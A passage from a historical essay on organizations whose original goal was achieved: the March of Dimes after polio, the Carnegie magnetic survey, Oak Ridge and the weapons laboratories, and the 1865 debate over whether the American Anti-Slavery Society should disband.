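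The four men chose arthritis and birth defects, which looked better than the other options. Both could disable children, and the children needed much the same rehabilitation as polio patients. Rivers told the others that a virus might cause arthritis, which would give the foundation's virologists work.

The staff saw problems with taking up birth defects. A 1957 planning paper warned that the foundation would have to refuse care to most of the affected children, because they had intellectual disabilities or multiple malformations that doctors could not yet treat. It also called the subject "undoubtedly unpleasant to the average person". The staff's solution was to present the work as a way of assuring people "more nearly perfect children". Dorothy Ducas, the foundation's publicist, reportedly coined the term "birth defects", probably as a softer alternative to "malformations" and "defectives".

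### Succession or displacement

Some of the leaders' reasons concerned whether the foundation could do any good, such as whether research had somewhere to start, whether their scientists knew anything relevant, and whether other agencies were already doing the work. Other reasons concerned keeping the foundation supplied with money and volunteers. One essential criterion was that the problem threaten people of every class in every region, because this suited "the strategy of the small gift and the broad base." Hookworm would have failed that test in 1909, since it was mainly a disease of the rural South.

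The fundraising criteria were defensible. A charity that depends on small gifts cannot help anyone by choosing a cause that nobody will give to. If O'Connor had chosen mental illness and the donors had left, psychiatric patients would have gained nothing. A programme's feasibility depended partly on its popularity, so a sensible board would have taken popularity into account.

But the defence covers only the choice between one new disease and another. The leaders had first asked whether the foundation had to close, and they answered mainly with evidence that the public still liked it. Glasser told O'Connor with some pride that no organization had ever changed its function by first studying what interested the public and then analysing unmet needs. That order suited an organization that had already decided to continue. Baghdady and Maddock describe no step in which the foundation compared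 a new programme with closing, or with giving the money to a body that already knew the field.

So the decision to continue looks more like goal displacement, while the choice of birth defects looks more like goal succession. The leaders seem to have believed in the work. At the Bahamas meeting they also took on obligations that a group interested only in survival might have dropped, including one to "finish polio".

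### The "flexible force"

O'Connor announced the expanded programme at the Waldorf-Astoria Hotel in New York on July 22, 1958. The organization shortened its name to the National Foundation. It would continue its work on polio and add research on other viral diseases, arthritis, birth defects and disorders of the central nervous system. It would also pay for the care of some children with arthritis or birth defects.

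The staff knew this might sound too broad. They had prepared suggested answers to reporters' likely questions, including whether the programme was "a blank check to do whatever you choose". Most of the press was friendly, and the *New York Times* thought the methods that had beaten polio would win similar victories elsewhere. But one journalist pointed out that the foundation had refused to join the United Fund, through which local charities raised money together, and was now setting up a large general health fund of its own.

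Donors were not interested. The foundation advertised arthritis, birth defects and polio as the "three faces of crippling", but people thought of arthritis as a normal part of old age and believed that polio was over. Birth defects were hard to raise money for because families often kept affected children at home or in institutions. O'Connor said the foundation was "aiming at a hidden target." By contrast, just over half of the public had said in the surveys for Sills's study that they knew someone who had had polio.

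By 1958 the foundation's revenue had fallen to $35 million, little more than half of what donors had given in 1954. Much of that fall came before the foundation announced its new programme in 1958, so the programme did not cause the slump. Contributions kept falling after the announcement, until 1964.

The foundation's promises to polio patients made this worse. It had given significant help to more than 80 percent of Americans with polio, and O'Connor had pledged to keep paying for their care under the new programme. He ended the aid in 1960, when many chapters were insolvent and in debt to hospitals.

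That year he also required every chapter to send 25 percent of its net campaign income to a new research fund at headquarters. He paid the hospitals by moving money from chapters with surpluses to chapters with debts. Headquarters merged chapters to save money and lost more volunteers than it had expected. Many chapters still thought of themselves as "the Polio Foundation", and their members found the end of patient aid especially painful.

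The foundation's experience after polio is poor evidence that its assets would transfer to a new problem. The research programme survived, but partly because O'Connor took money from the chapters and stopped helping patients. Much of the volunteers' and donors' loyalty turned out to be to the fight against polio. The foundation also lacked expertise in its new diseases, so O'Connor hired William Clark, a rheumatologist, and Virginia Apgar, an anaesthesiologist already famous for the Apgar score, a quick assessment of a newborn's condition.

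### The quarrel over arthritis

Arthritis already had a charity, the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation. After its chapters voted down a merger, it asked O'Connor to stay out of the field for a year while the two sides talked. He replied that there was plenty left to do and that "individual diseases are not the personal property of individual organizations."

He was right that nobody owns a disease, but two national charities were now asking the same public for money to fight arthritis. Some representatives of the older charity told the press that the National Foundation did not cooperate with other health agencies. In 1963 the older charity's parent body, the American Rheumatism Association, opened talks on a single organization because it worried about confusing the public, duplicating expenses and dividing people's loyalty. The talks led to the Arthritis Foundation, formed in 1964 with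 Clark as its president.

By then the National Foundation was supporting 27 arthritis centres in hospitals and medical schools. Clark had designed them so that doctors from several specialties would plan each patient's treatment together. O'Connor said that his organization had given the arthritis fight "the leadership it needed to get it on solid ground." His claim has some support, since the reconstituted charity took its president from his staff. Still, the two charities competed for six years before arriving at roughly the single organization that their national officers had wanted at the start.

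### Recovery with a single cause

With polio under control and arthritis outside its program, the foundation concentrated on birth defects. It expanded its public education campaign and held its first national conference to train volunteers. In 1965 contributions rose for the first time in a decade.

Baghdady and Maddock attribute the recovery mainly to this narrowing. They conclude that a new mission has to be as compelling, focused and easy to understand as the old one. The timing fits, but the narrowing was not the only change at the time. The journalism scholar Ellen Gerl gives much of the credit to Apgar, whom the foundation had hired to help manage a $6.1 million research agenda. Apgar turned out to be a gifted publicist, and she travelled around the country explaining birth defects to people who had thought of them as a family disgrace.

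The thalidomide disaster also drew attention to birth defects. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe limb defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Reportedly fewer than twenty Americans were affected, because the Food and Drug Administration had kept the drug off the market, but photographs in American magazines in 1962 frightened many more. Donations kept falling for two more years, so fear of thalidomide was not enough to bring donors back. In the middle of the decade, epidemics of rubella, an infection that can harm a fetus, drew attention to birth defects again. With only one organization to study and several changes so close together, nobody can say how much of the 1965 rise in donations came from the narrower mission.

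The recovery was also smaller than it looks. Contributions did not return to their 1954 level until the 1980s, and those figures are not adjusted for inflation. Prices had roughly quadrupled by 1985, so $64 million bought about a quarter of what it had in 1954.

### What the new mission achieved

By late 1964 the foundation was supporting 51 centres for the treatment and study of birth defects. Its grants also helped build medical genetics as a field. One went to Robert Guthrie, who invented a test for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that causes intellectual disability unless the child follows a special diet. The foundation helped pay to build and run the Salk Institute in California.

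Its work on newborn care may have helped more people. In its own history, the March of Dimes credits Apgar with drawing attention to premature birth as early as 1960, and with playing a leading part in convening the committee that published *Toward Improving the Outcome of Pregnancy* in 1976. The report proposed organizing hospitals by region, so that the sickest babies and women with the riskiest pregnancies would go to the hospitals best equipped to treat them. The foundation paid for newborn intensive care and for training. One of its grantees, T. Allen Merritt, developed an early form of surfactant, a substance that helps premature babies' lungs stay open.

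In 1998 the organization started a campaign to persuade women to take folic acid, a vitamin that lowers the risk of birth defects of the brain and spine. These defects became less common, but the March of Dimes can claim only part of the credit, because the US Public Health Service had already recommended the vitamin and the Food and Drug Administration required manufacturers to add it to grain products.

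Dron is more critical. Polio was one viral disease that a vaccine could prevent, whereas "birth defects" was a category the foundation had largely put together itself. Its staff at first estimated that there were more than 600 kinds, from webbed toes to conditions no baby could survive. A federal programme for disabled children was tracking six in the 1950s. Even so, the foundation reused the language of its polio campaign and told donors that research would eliminate birth defects. In a 1959 speech to volunteers in New Jersey, Apgar looked forward to the day when they would read that "the cause of cleft palate has been found".

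The foundation had no vaccine to offer in the meantime, so it gave women advice. In September 1962, just after the thalidomide story broke, it brought together consultants who agreed on a public education programme for women of childbearing age and even adolescents. The programme would urge them to have medical examinations before marriage and pregnancy, to be careful with drugs and radiation, and to give up habits such as smoking. Apgar wrote in her notes of the meeting that there was "no scientific proof in human beings" for any of this. The advice on smoking turned out to be right, but Dron complains that the publicity made a baby's disability look like the result of the mother's carelessness, when often she could not have prevented it.

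The meaning of "prevention" changed too. By the late 1960s doctors could detect some conditions by testing the fluid around the fetus, and some parents then chose abortion. The foundation helped fund clinics that offered these tests. It tried to stay neutral on abortion, describing the choice to end a pregnancy as "a parental decision" in a 1972 internal memorandum. In that year's annual report, it put less emphasis on eliminating birth defects and more on the health of mothers and infants.

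Dron's criticism is convincing for birth defects as a category but less convincing for individual conditions. Rubella vaccination, a special diet for phenylketonuria and folic acid each worked much as the polio vaccine had, by preventing a particular harm with a known cause. The foundation could have taken on a few such conditions in turn and announced when it had finished with each. Instead, it chose a category that would always contain something unsolved. Dron observes that the difficulty of eliminating birth defects "ensured long-term program viability". The staff probably did not plan this, but it meant that O'Connor's successors would not have to face his question again.

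### If the foundation had closed

O'Connor's last premise, that closing would have been a waste, cannot be tested properly because no similar polio foundation closed in 1955 to compare with the March of Dimes. A list of the foundation's achievements is not enough to show that he was right, because some of them would have happened without it.

Others were already working on birth defects. The Association for the Aid of Crippled Children, a New York charity, had begun to emphasize research on pregnancy and held a conference on malformations and premature birth in 1952. Its director exchanged letters and had lunch with Glasser while Glasser was looking for a new mission. In 1953 Congress paid for large studies of how problems at birth were related to cerebral palsy, and the National Institutes of Health set up a panel on human embryology and development the next year. These efforts might have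 grown more slowly without the foundation's grants and Apgar's publicity, but they would very likely have continued.

If the foundation had closed, its donors might have given their money to other charities or kept it. Many of them stopped giving to the foundation anyway, and nobody seems to have traced what they did with the money instead.

It is also unclear how much of the organization O'Connor saved. In The NonProfit Times' *March Of Dimes Grappling As 80th Birthday Approaches*, the philanthropy scholar Kirsten Grønbjerg says that a real change of mission is almost like starting a new organization, because a charity's staff, donors and values are all tied to the old mission. That describes the National Foundation quite well. It hired new experts for its new diseases, and in 1970 its chapters began holding sponsored walks, which became its main way of raising money. By 2008 it had 52 chapters,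 down from 3,100 fifty years earlier. But it kept Rivers's research programme, and in 1976 it took the name of its old fundraising campaign because people remembered it.

A new charity for birth defects would have had none of those advantages, but it also would not have had the hospital debt or spent several years explaining to the public that it no longer worked mainly on polio. The choice between a new charity and the existing one was therefore closer than O'Connor thought, though I would not assume that anyone would have founded a new one in 1958, when so few people were willing to talk about birth defects.

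### Premature birth and the health of mothers

The organization has changed its focus again since then. In 2003 it started a campaign against premature birth, aiming to cut the national rate by at least 15 percent by 2010, from 11.9 to 10.1 percent of births. This was a much clearer goal than the one O'Connor had announced in 1958, since anyone could check whether it had been met. The rate kept rising for several years. In 2005 the organization added premature birth to its mission statement, and in 2008, two years before the deadline, it extended the campaign to 2020.

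The U.S. preterm birth rate was 10.41 percent in 2025, the same as the year before, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Preterm Birth Rate Holds at 10.41% as Racial Gaps Persist* (2026). It is not strictly comparable with figures from before 2014, when federal statisticians changed how they estimate the length of a pregnancy. The March of Dimes grades the country each year on its preterm birth rate, and gave it a D+ in November 2026. Over the previous three years, the rate was 14.8 percent for babies of Black mothers and 9.5 percent for babies of white mothers. That gap has a lot to do with poverty and access to medical care, which a research charity can do little about by itself.

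Perhaps for that reason, the organization now does much more than research. Its stated mission is to lead "the fight for the health of all moms and babies", which is broader than birth defects and nearly as hard to complete as O'Connor's original programme. It runs mobile clinics for pregnant women and new mothers. March of Dimes (2026) announced the newest, on the Navajo Nation in Arizona, that November. In 2024 it also supported more than 52,000 families with babies in newborn intensive care, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*.

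Its income has fallen a lot over this period. The figures below come from several sources, and the last column gives their rough value in 2025 dollars, based on the US consumer price index.

| Year | Income | In 2025 dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 (contributions only) | more than $64 million | about $770 million | Baghdady and Maddock |
| 1958 | $35 million | about $390 million | Baghdady and Maddock |
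| About 2007 | more than $244 million | about $380 million | Baghdady and Maddock |
| 2012 | $219 million | about $310 million | The NonProfit Times |
| 2016 | $172 million | about $230 million | The NonProfit Times |
| 2019 | $129.6 million | about $160 million | Grantable |
| 2025 | $85.2 million | $85 million | Grantable |

*March of Dimes Inc* (2026), Grantable's summary of the organization's tax filings, gives the 2019 and 2025 figures. Adjusted for inflation, the March of Dimes took in about as much around 2007 as the National Foundation had in 1958, in the middle of its slump, and about half of what donors had given in 1954. By 2025 its income was about a ninth of the 1954 level.

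Much of the recent fall came from the sponsored walk, March for Babies. It grossed about $110 million a year in the mid-2000s and $85 million in 2016, and by then many other charities were holding walks and races. March of Dimes (2025) reported that the 2025 walk raised more than $15 million from 37,000 registered walkers. That total may leave out some sponsorship, since the tax return for 2024 lists $45.1 million for the walk and other events together.

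The organization ran a deficit every year from at least 2012 to 2016, and by the end of that period it owed $13 million more than it owned. It cut more than 100 jobs in 2017, put its headquarters up for sale and decided to move to the Washington area. At that point it still had between 900 and 1,000 employees. In 2024 it employed 429 people over the year and finished with net assets of $0.7 million. In 2025 it had a surplus of about $1 million. It made 24 grants that year, all for research and medical work, totaling $4.9 million, or about 6 percent of its spending.

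## Research laboratories whose first problem was finished

After polio, O'Connor had more success keeping the March of Dimes's research network than keeping its volunteers. A research laboratory relies on scientists, instruments and a lot of unwritten practical skill rather than on volunteers, and one patron or government usually pays for all of it. It should be easier to move to a new problem than a mass charity, if its people and instruments are useful elsewhere. The Carnegie Institution's magnetic survey, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the American nuclear weapons laboratories all faced the question of whether theirs were.

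### How far the magnetic survey got

The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a privately endowed research organization, set up its Department of Terrestrial Magnetism in 1904. Its first director, Louis Bauer, wanted to map the Earth's magnetic field and, if possible, explain it. Sailors needed the map because a compass points away from true north by an angle that varies from place to place and drifts over the years. Brown's *Centennial History of the Carnegie Institution of Washington* explains that Bauer had to work fast because measurements spread over decades would be hard to combine into one map.

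Bauer chartered a wooden ship, the *Galilee*, and then commissioned the *Carnegie*, whose bronze and copper fittings would not disturb a compass. Other observers crossed the Sahara and the Himalayas. According to Carnegie Science's *Expeditions and Observatories*, they set up about 2,500 measuring stations in 94 countries and colonies in the first ten years, and Bauer estimated that the survey was already two-thirds done.

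In November 1929 the *Carnegie* exploded while taking on gasoline in Samoa, killing the captain and the cabin boy. By then the department had surveyed all the oceans several times, according to *Magnetic Changes* by Heck (1938), who ran the US government's own magnetic work. On land, observers had measured about 4,800 points by the end of 1923, and the Carnegie Institution reported that about 400 of the latest 500 were return visits to old stations. So a first map was close to finished. The institution's president, John Merriam, had laid up the *Carnegie* after 1921 because he saw no need for more ocean expeditions. When it sailed again in 1928, the crew also had extensive oceanographic research to do, as *The Last Cruise of the Carnegie* (Paul, 1932) describes.

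But magnetic maps go out of date. Heck wrote that nobody could predict the changes more than a year or two ahead, and that an error of several degrees seemed to have developed in part of the Indian Ocean since the *Carnegie* last crossed it. The institution did not replace the ship. The US Navy started a new ocean survey in 1951, using aircraft and an instrument that grew out of wartime submarine detectors. *Airborne Geomagnetic Surveys by the United States Hydrographic Office* (Stockard, 1955) reports that the first plane covered about 60,000 nautical miles of the North Atlantic in roughly a year. The *Carnegie* had needed about three years to sail that far. By then, mariners had spent two decades using charts that were slowly getting worse, and in 1955 much of the world's magnetic charting still relied on the *Carnegie*'s data.

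Bauer's other aim, to explain where the Earth's magnetism came from, was further from being achieved. Paul wrote in 1932 that nobody knew. The people who later traced it to molten iron moving in the planet's core were mostly theorists elsewhere.

### From compasses to protons

The department had started on something new well before it stopped surveying. Its remit included atmospheric electricity, so in 1925 one of its physicists, Gregory Breit, and a graduate student, Merle Tuve, bounced radio pulses off the electrically charged layer high above the Earth. But Tuve wanted to study the atomic nucleus, and he considered applying for a fellowship to join Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, England. Cornell's *Merle Antony Tuve* recounts how the department's assistant director, John Fleming, talked him out of it by offering to let him spend part of his time developing particle accelerators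 if he spent the rest on radio.

Tuve's first accelerators used a Tesla coil, which reached 5.2 million volts but only in spikes too brief to bring many protons up to full speed. He made better progress after 1931 with a generator Robert Van de Graaff had invented at Princeton. In 1935 and 1936 Tuve's group measured how protons scatter off one another and found that at very short distances an attractive force overcomes their electrical repulsion, which helps explain why atomic nuclei hold together. According to *Merle Antony Tuve* (Abelson, 1996), a memoir by a physicist who had worked at the department, two of Tuve's colleagues confirmed the fission of uranium in January 1939, within a day of hearing about it.

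The survey gave the physicists an instrument shop, a laboratory building and a patient employer, but few colleagues who could help, because taking compass readings at sea did not teach people about protons. Some people did move from survey work into physics. Scott Forbush, who measured gravity during the *Carnegie*'s last cruise, later discovered that the Sun emits cosmic rays. Oliver Gish, who tested radiation instruments for the same cruise, studied thunderstorms from the air with George Wait in 1947 and 1948. They found that in some storms electric current flowed in the opposite direction from the current in fair weather. This finding was relevant to a question from the survey years about how the Earth keeps its negative charge when that charge constantly leaks into the air.

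The department's quickest change of subject came in August 1940, after Tuve heard radio reports of a German air raid on England. He thought a tiny radio inside an anti-aircraft shell could detonate the shell near its target. The radio's vacuum tubes would have to survive being fired from a gun, so the next day Richard Roberts began dropping tubes cased in lead from the top of a building onto a steel plate. The project to develop these proximity fuzes had outgrown the department by 1942, when Tuve moved it to the new Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. By the end of the war, manufacturers had made 22 million of the fuzes.

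Tuve returned as director in 1946, with a professional staff of about fifteen, and ended the survey in an orderly way. The department gave its observatories in Australia and Peru to the local governments. It also published two volumes in 1947 compiling four decades of results, according to Carnegie Science's *World Magnetic Survey*. Tuve then said that physics is what physicists do, and declared the department a physics department.

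The institution's president, Vannevar Bush, would not take government money for peacetime research. Tuve agreed, although this meant the department could not afford the next generation of accelerators. He looked for subjects in which a few people could still make a difference. One group dated ancient rocks by their radioactive decay. Tuve studied the Earth's crust by recording the tremors from explosions hundreds of kilometres away, and in 1952 he took up radio astronomy with a borrowed German radar dish. The department was a leading centre of radio astronomy from 1953 until 1965, when others used federal money to get better equipment.

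Tuve also chaired a committee that developed image tubes, which amplify faint light electronically and made dozens of telescopes about ten times as effective. Two of the department's astronomers, Vera Rubin and Kent Ford, used one to measure the rotation of the Andromeda galaxy, and their result, published in 1970, became early evidence for dark matter. The department kept its old name until 2020, when Carnegie merged it with the institution's Geophysical Laboratory.

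This is a good record, but it shows less than it might seem to about what to do at the moment of obsolescence, because nobody had to find a new problem in a hurry. Twenty years before the survey closed, Fleming had already hired the person whose work would replace it, and the endowment paid for both kinds of work in the meantime.

### Weinberg's case for redeployment

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Tennessee, began in 1943 as part of the atomic bomb project. It almost lost its purpose in 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission decided to concentrate reactor research at Argonne, near Chicago. Alvin Weinberg, who had just taken over the physics division at Oak Ridge, went to see Argonne's director. According to the laboratory's *Weinberg saves ORNL*, the two men agreed informally that Oak Ridge would build exotic research reactors and stay out of power reactors.

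Weinberg later became director, and in the 1960s he argued that large laboratories should move on when their problems ran out. In July 1967 he wrote that nuclear energy was a vast but "finite" problem, so the world would someday have to turn its nuclear laboratories to newer and more pressing problems (Weinberg, in *Redeployment of the National Laboratories*). He also thought the government needed laboratories that could work for it as a whole, whereas each existing one belonged to a single agency. He believed that taking on other agencies' problems would teach a laboratory how to do this without losing its strength.

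However, the main goal of nuclear energy was an economical breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes, and nobody had built one. Weinberg wanted fuel costs of about three-hundredths of a cent per kilowatt-hour and construction costs of about $100 per kilowatt. Until a breeder met those targets, he thought any redeployment that distracted from it was premature. He worried that researchers would become too dispersed to come back together for a big project.

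Weinberg was most comfortable with new work that grew out of the old, such as using cheap nuclear power to desalt seawater. The laws of thermodynamics require at least 3 kilowatt-hours to desalt 1,000 gallons. He calculated that a breeder reactor could supply that energy for about half a cent. He thought water would be cheap enough for farming at 10 cents per 1,000 gallons, which left more than 9 cents for all other costs.

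Other new work was further from reactors. Weinberg had coined "technological fix" in 1965 for engineering that gets around a social problem, and according to Johnston (2018), he hoped big science could take on social problems as a new "Apollo project". Congressional committees also wanted the commission's laboratories to diversify. Oak Ridge hired its first social scientists to study how people respond to stress, as part of a civil defence project that also designed underground shelters and radiation shielding for livestock. By the late 1960s, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, its Biology Division had more than 400 employees, and the laboratory was studying how chemicals contribute to cancer. It later took up environmental research and, in the 1970s, research on non-nuclear energy.

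The results were mixed. In desalination, Oak Ridge engineers designed evaporators four times as efficient as other models of the time, and a team under Kurt Kraus improved reverse osmosis, which forces seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. A later account by Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that almost half of desalination plants used reverse osmosis, but that apart from one new plant in India they got their heat from oil or gas. Nuclear heat, which connected desalination to the laboratory's original problem, was therefore little used. The nuclear war that the civil defence group had planned for never came, although the laboratory says some of the group's strategies proved useful in natural disasters. William Fulkerson, in recollections published by the laboratory, says that the activity of the late 1960s and early 1970s transformed the place. He is probably right, but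 a change in the laboratory is not evidence of progress on the problems it took up.

Weinberg's condition was never met, because the country still has no economical breeder. Congress stopped funding a demonstration plant at Oak Ridge in 1983. If the laboratory had waited for the breeder before taking up anything else, it would have been in serious trouble by then. This is an argument for redeploying early, contrary to Weinberg's own advice.

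The laboratory's fiftieth-anniversary history, in the ORNL Review (1992), gives another reason why the laboratory survived. In principle, an atomic energy laboratory closes when its problems are solved, when companies take them over, or when people stop thinking they matter. But the commission had called its laboratories "national", so they could work on any problem of national importance. The history attributes this choice to foresight, or perhaps luck, and says the name more or less guaranteed immortality. This was good for the staff, but it deprived taxpayers of one of the few occasions on which somebody might have asked whether the laboratory should continue.

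### The weapons laboratories after the Cold War

By the mid-1990s, the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons, and treaties were due to cut the US arsenal by 79 percent by 2003. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which designed the weapons, and Sandia, which did the engineering, had been built for an arms race that was over. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Department of Energy* (1995) that the national laboratories lacked clearly defined missions.

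A task force led by Robert Galvin of Motorola spent ten months studying the Department of Energy's laboratories, including Oak Ridge. Its report, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), is unusually blunt. The task force found it "ironic" that the laboratories were searching so hard for "new missions" when important work remained in their old ones, such as cleaning up radioactive waste from weapons production. It thought the system was too large for its work and that it was unrealistic for the laboratories to keep their size by claiming new missions.

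Alvin Trivelpiece, then Oak Ridge's director, had suggested sustainable development in energy, the environment and the economy as a mission for the laboratories. Others wanted the laboratories to help American industry compete. The task force rejected technology development as a mission where private companies would benefit most.

It did not object to every new project, but asked whether universities, companies or other government bodies were already doing the work well. It thought the laboratories had an advantage in long, risky research that needed very expensive equipment and teams from several disciplines. It wanted the government to compare each laboratory regularly with other research bodies and use the results to decide whether to close, merge or expand programmes.

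The report's weak point is the mission it offered in place of the new ones. The task force said that virtually everything the laboratories did "is" energy, including the atomic bomb, and summed up their purpose as "serving the energy opportunities". This purpose covers both hydrogen bombs and windmills, so it will not help a director decide what to stop doing.

The government had a much more specific task for the weapons laboratories. Designers had relied on underground nuclear tests to find out whether weapons worked. The Department of Energy replaced these tests with science-based stockpile stewardship, which means keeping the existing weapons safe and reliable without nuclear explosions. Staff inspect weapons in the stockpile for signs of ageing. They use conventional explosives to study how parts behave when crushed, and they build computer simulations and check them against data from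 old tests. If a part has deteriorated, they first try to replace it. The task force ranked attracting and keeping skilled people above all of this, because a country that does not test its weapons depends heavily on the judgement of people who understand them.

The weapons and many of the people were the same, but the laboratories' problem had been redefined from how to design a better bomb to how to know that an old one still works. Stewardship was also a large remaining duty, which the task force called an "irrevocable obligation" for at least forty more years.

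Stewardship has lasted. The United States went three decades after the report without a nuclear test, and the laboratories' directors told the government year after year that it did not need one. The evidence that the weapons would work comes mostly from the laboratories paid to maintain them, so outsiders cannot check it very well, but no other organization could easily have taken over the job.

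The Galvin task force had less effect on the size of the laboratory system. It expected cuts to fall mainly on weapons design, where Los Alamos and Livermore duplicated each other, and it called the way the government ran the laboratories "broken". According to Yarris (1995), in *Galvin Task Force releases findings on DOE's national laboratories*, it recommended that the Department of Energy become a "world class customer" that pays for results and does not tell scientists how to get them. The government kept ownership of the laboratories, and Los Alamos and Livermore both still design weapons.

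### When the abilities carried over

In all three cases the most general equipment was the easiest to reuse. Electronics, machine shops and computers are useful for almost any physical problem. The *Carnegie*, by contrast, was highly specialized. Its builders had spent heavily to keep iron out of it, which was essential for measuring magnetism but didn't help with measuring sea temperature.

The new problem also had to resemble the old one in its daily work, though not necessarily in its subject. A proximity fuze has nothing to do with the Earth's magnetism, but Tuve's group already knew radio and vacuum tubes. Oak Ridge's engineers knew a lot about moving heat, so they could design better evaporators. Civil defence was obviously related to nuclear weapons, yet the laboratory had to hire new kinds of people to study how the public would behave. Alignment researchers work mainly with computers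 and mathematics, so by this standard they could move to quite a wide range of problems.

The last condition was a funder who needed the result. The Navy wanted fuzes that worked and would have noticed quickly if they did not. Presidents need to know whether their nuclear weapons are reliable. Nobody needed nuclear desalination in the same way once other methods were cheaper. The Carnegie Institution is a partial exception, because it had no particular use for the age of rocks or the rotation of galaxies. It could let fifteen people follow their curiosity and drop a subject when others overtook them. That is much harder to justify at a laboratory with thousands of employees, because the director has to find work for all of them.

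### Paying the scientists instead

The achievements of these laboratories do not prove that keeping them was the best use of the money. The Carnegie Institution could have closed the department when the survey ended and given grants to good physicists wherever they worked.

Tuve's career gives this objection some support. He would probably have studied the nucleus in Cambridge if Fleming had not hired him, and Rutherford's laboratory there split the lithium nucleus with accelerated protons in 1932, before Tuve's accelerator was ready. The generator that rescued his programme came from Van de Graaff, who was working at Princeton on a National Research Council fellowship, just the kind of grant the objection refers to. Ernest Lawrence, Tuve's childhood friend, built the cyclotron at the University of California. The membrane that first made reverse osmosis practical for desalination came from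 Sidney Loeb and Srinivasa Sourirajan at another campus of the same university, not from Oak Ridge.

One point in the laboratories' favour is that a separate group with its own equipment can catch other people's mistakes. In 1933 Tuve's group repeated Cambridge experiments that seemed to show protons breaking up heavier elements, and saw far fewer disintegrations. They suspected boron contamination, perhaps from borax soap. The next year they traced a puzzling result from Lawrence's laboratory to contamination as well. They then made their own error about radioactivity in carbon, which Tuve discovered by visiting his rivals in California. A well-funded university group could have done the same checking, but the world had very few accelerators then, so closing one of the groups would have been a real loss.

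An existing laboratory can also start work quickly. Roberts began testing tubes the day after Tuve had the idea because the people and the workshop were already there, and the team was used to working together. Individual grants would have left those people in different cities. But the fuze is not evidence that the department itself had to survive, because within two years the team had taken its skills to a new laboratory with a new employer.

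The objection is weakest for stockpile stewardship. That work needs secret data, dangerous materials and people who have spent years with the same weapons, none of which a professor with a grant has. Most of the other new work at the national laboratories did not require these things, so the task force wanted the laboratories to keep competing for it.

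## When members disagree about whether the goal has been reached

Merle Tuve could declare his department a physics department because he ran it, but a campaigning society belongs to its members, who may disagree about whether they have won. The American Anti-Slavery Society debated whether to disband in New York in May 1865, a month after Robert E. Lee surrendered the Confederacy's main army. William Lloyd Garrison, its most famous founder, wanted to close it, but most of the members who voted wanted to carry on.

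The majority's reasons are the best argument that large problems usually change form rather than end. A campaign needs a specific target, such as a law or an institution, but the wrong behind it is often larger, so a formal victory can leave much of that wrong in place.

### Garrison's case for closing

William Lloyd Garrison, who edited the Boston weekly the *Liberator*, helped found the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1833. In January 1865 Congress passed the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, and that spring the states were voting on whether to ratify it. According to the notice of the society's May meeting, in The Liberator Files' *Annual Meeting of the American Anti-Slavery Society*, some members wanted to dissolve the society at once, some wanted to wait for the official proclamation of the amendment, and others wanted to continue until Black Americans had all their civil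 rights.

Garrison proposed dissolving the society, telling its members that it would be "an absurdity to maintain an anti-slavery society after slavery is dead". Henry Clarke Wright had made the same point in a letter to Garrison in March, arguing that the society should end with slavery. The editors' introduction to Douglass's speech *In What New Skin Will the Old Snake Come Forth?* (1865) summarizes the debate.

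Garrison, nearly 60 and worn out, proposed dissolving the society, but he agreed that abolitionists should work for Black suffrage. Oliver Johnson, who edited the society's newspaper, wrote to him on May 3, 1865, urging him to be "clear and emphatic" that dissolving meant readjusting to their duties, not shirking them. So the two sides agreed on much of what remained to be done, and disagreed mainly about whether this society should do it.

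Garrison explained his reasons more fully that December, when he closed his newspaper. In *The Liberator*'s "Valedictory", he wrote that the freed people still suffered "many cruel wrongs" and that he intended to keep working. But the paper's purpose had been to end slavery, and he wanted new organizations to do the rest, "with more abundant means, and with millions instead of hundreds for allies". He also noted that many people who now held exactly the views *The Liberator* had always advocated still refused to read a single issue.

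A serious argument for closing a successful campaign is that a new organization can recruit people the old one offended. Abolitionists, for example, had spent thirty years insulting churches, political parties and the Constitution, and some people would never forgive them for it.

### The case for carrying on

Wendell Phillips, a Boston lawyer and abolitionist orator, proposed that the society continue until "the liberty of the negro" was "beyond peril". The simplest reason to wait was that slavery was still legal in Kentucky and Delaware when the members met. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Farewell to The Liberator* (2015), the Thirteenth Amendment was not ratified by enough states until December 6, and the government proclaimed it on December 18, eleven days before Garrison's last issue.

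Waiting for ratification would have settled the matter within the year, but the society's founding documents had promised more than abolition. Article II of the *Constitution of the American Anti-Slavery Society* (Teaching American History) commits the society to "the entire abolition of Slavery in the United States." Article III commits it to improving the condition of Black Americans and removing public prejudice, so that they could share equally with whites in "civil and religious privileges". The *Declaration of Sentiments* (Teaching American History), the founders' manifesto that Garrison himself drafted, ends with a pledge to secure to Black Americans all the rights that belonged to them "as men, and as Americans".

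The Civil War Monitor's *Abolitionists at War* argues that Garrison narrowed his goal during the war. When the war began, most abolitionists dropped their hostility to the government and worked to turn the fight for the Union into a fight against slavery. In the process, on this account, Garrison and his supporters adopted the politicians' more moderate aims. This may well describe Garrison, but Phillips and Frederick Douglass had also backed the war, and in 1865 they still wanted equal rights.

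Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become the most famous Black abolitionist, based his speech to the meeting on the society's own past work. In the 1840s it had sent him to Rhode Island to fight a proposed state constitution because it contained the word "white". In Massachusetts, abolitionist women had petitioned the legislature to remove the same word from the marriage law. Everyone had called this anti-slavery work at the time, although it freed nobody. He also quoted Edmund Quincy, now on Garrison's side, who had once said that Massachusetts was a slave state as long as "white" was on its statute book.

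Douglass then explained how slavery could survive its abolition. The amendment would end the ownership of people, but state legislatures would still decide who could testify in court. If a southern state barred Black witnesses from testifying against whites, a white man could break into a Black family's house and attack them, and no court could punish him unless another white person had seen it. Douglass thought this plausible because Illinois, Indiana and Ohio had all had such laws without having slavery. A legislature could also forbid Black people to own guns or hold meetings. He concluded that slavery would not be over until Black men had the vote, and that it would otherwise return under another name.

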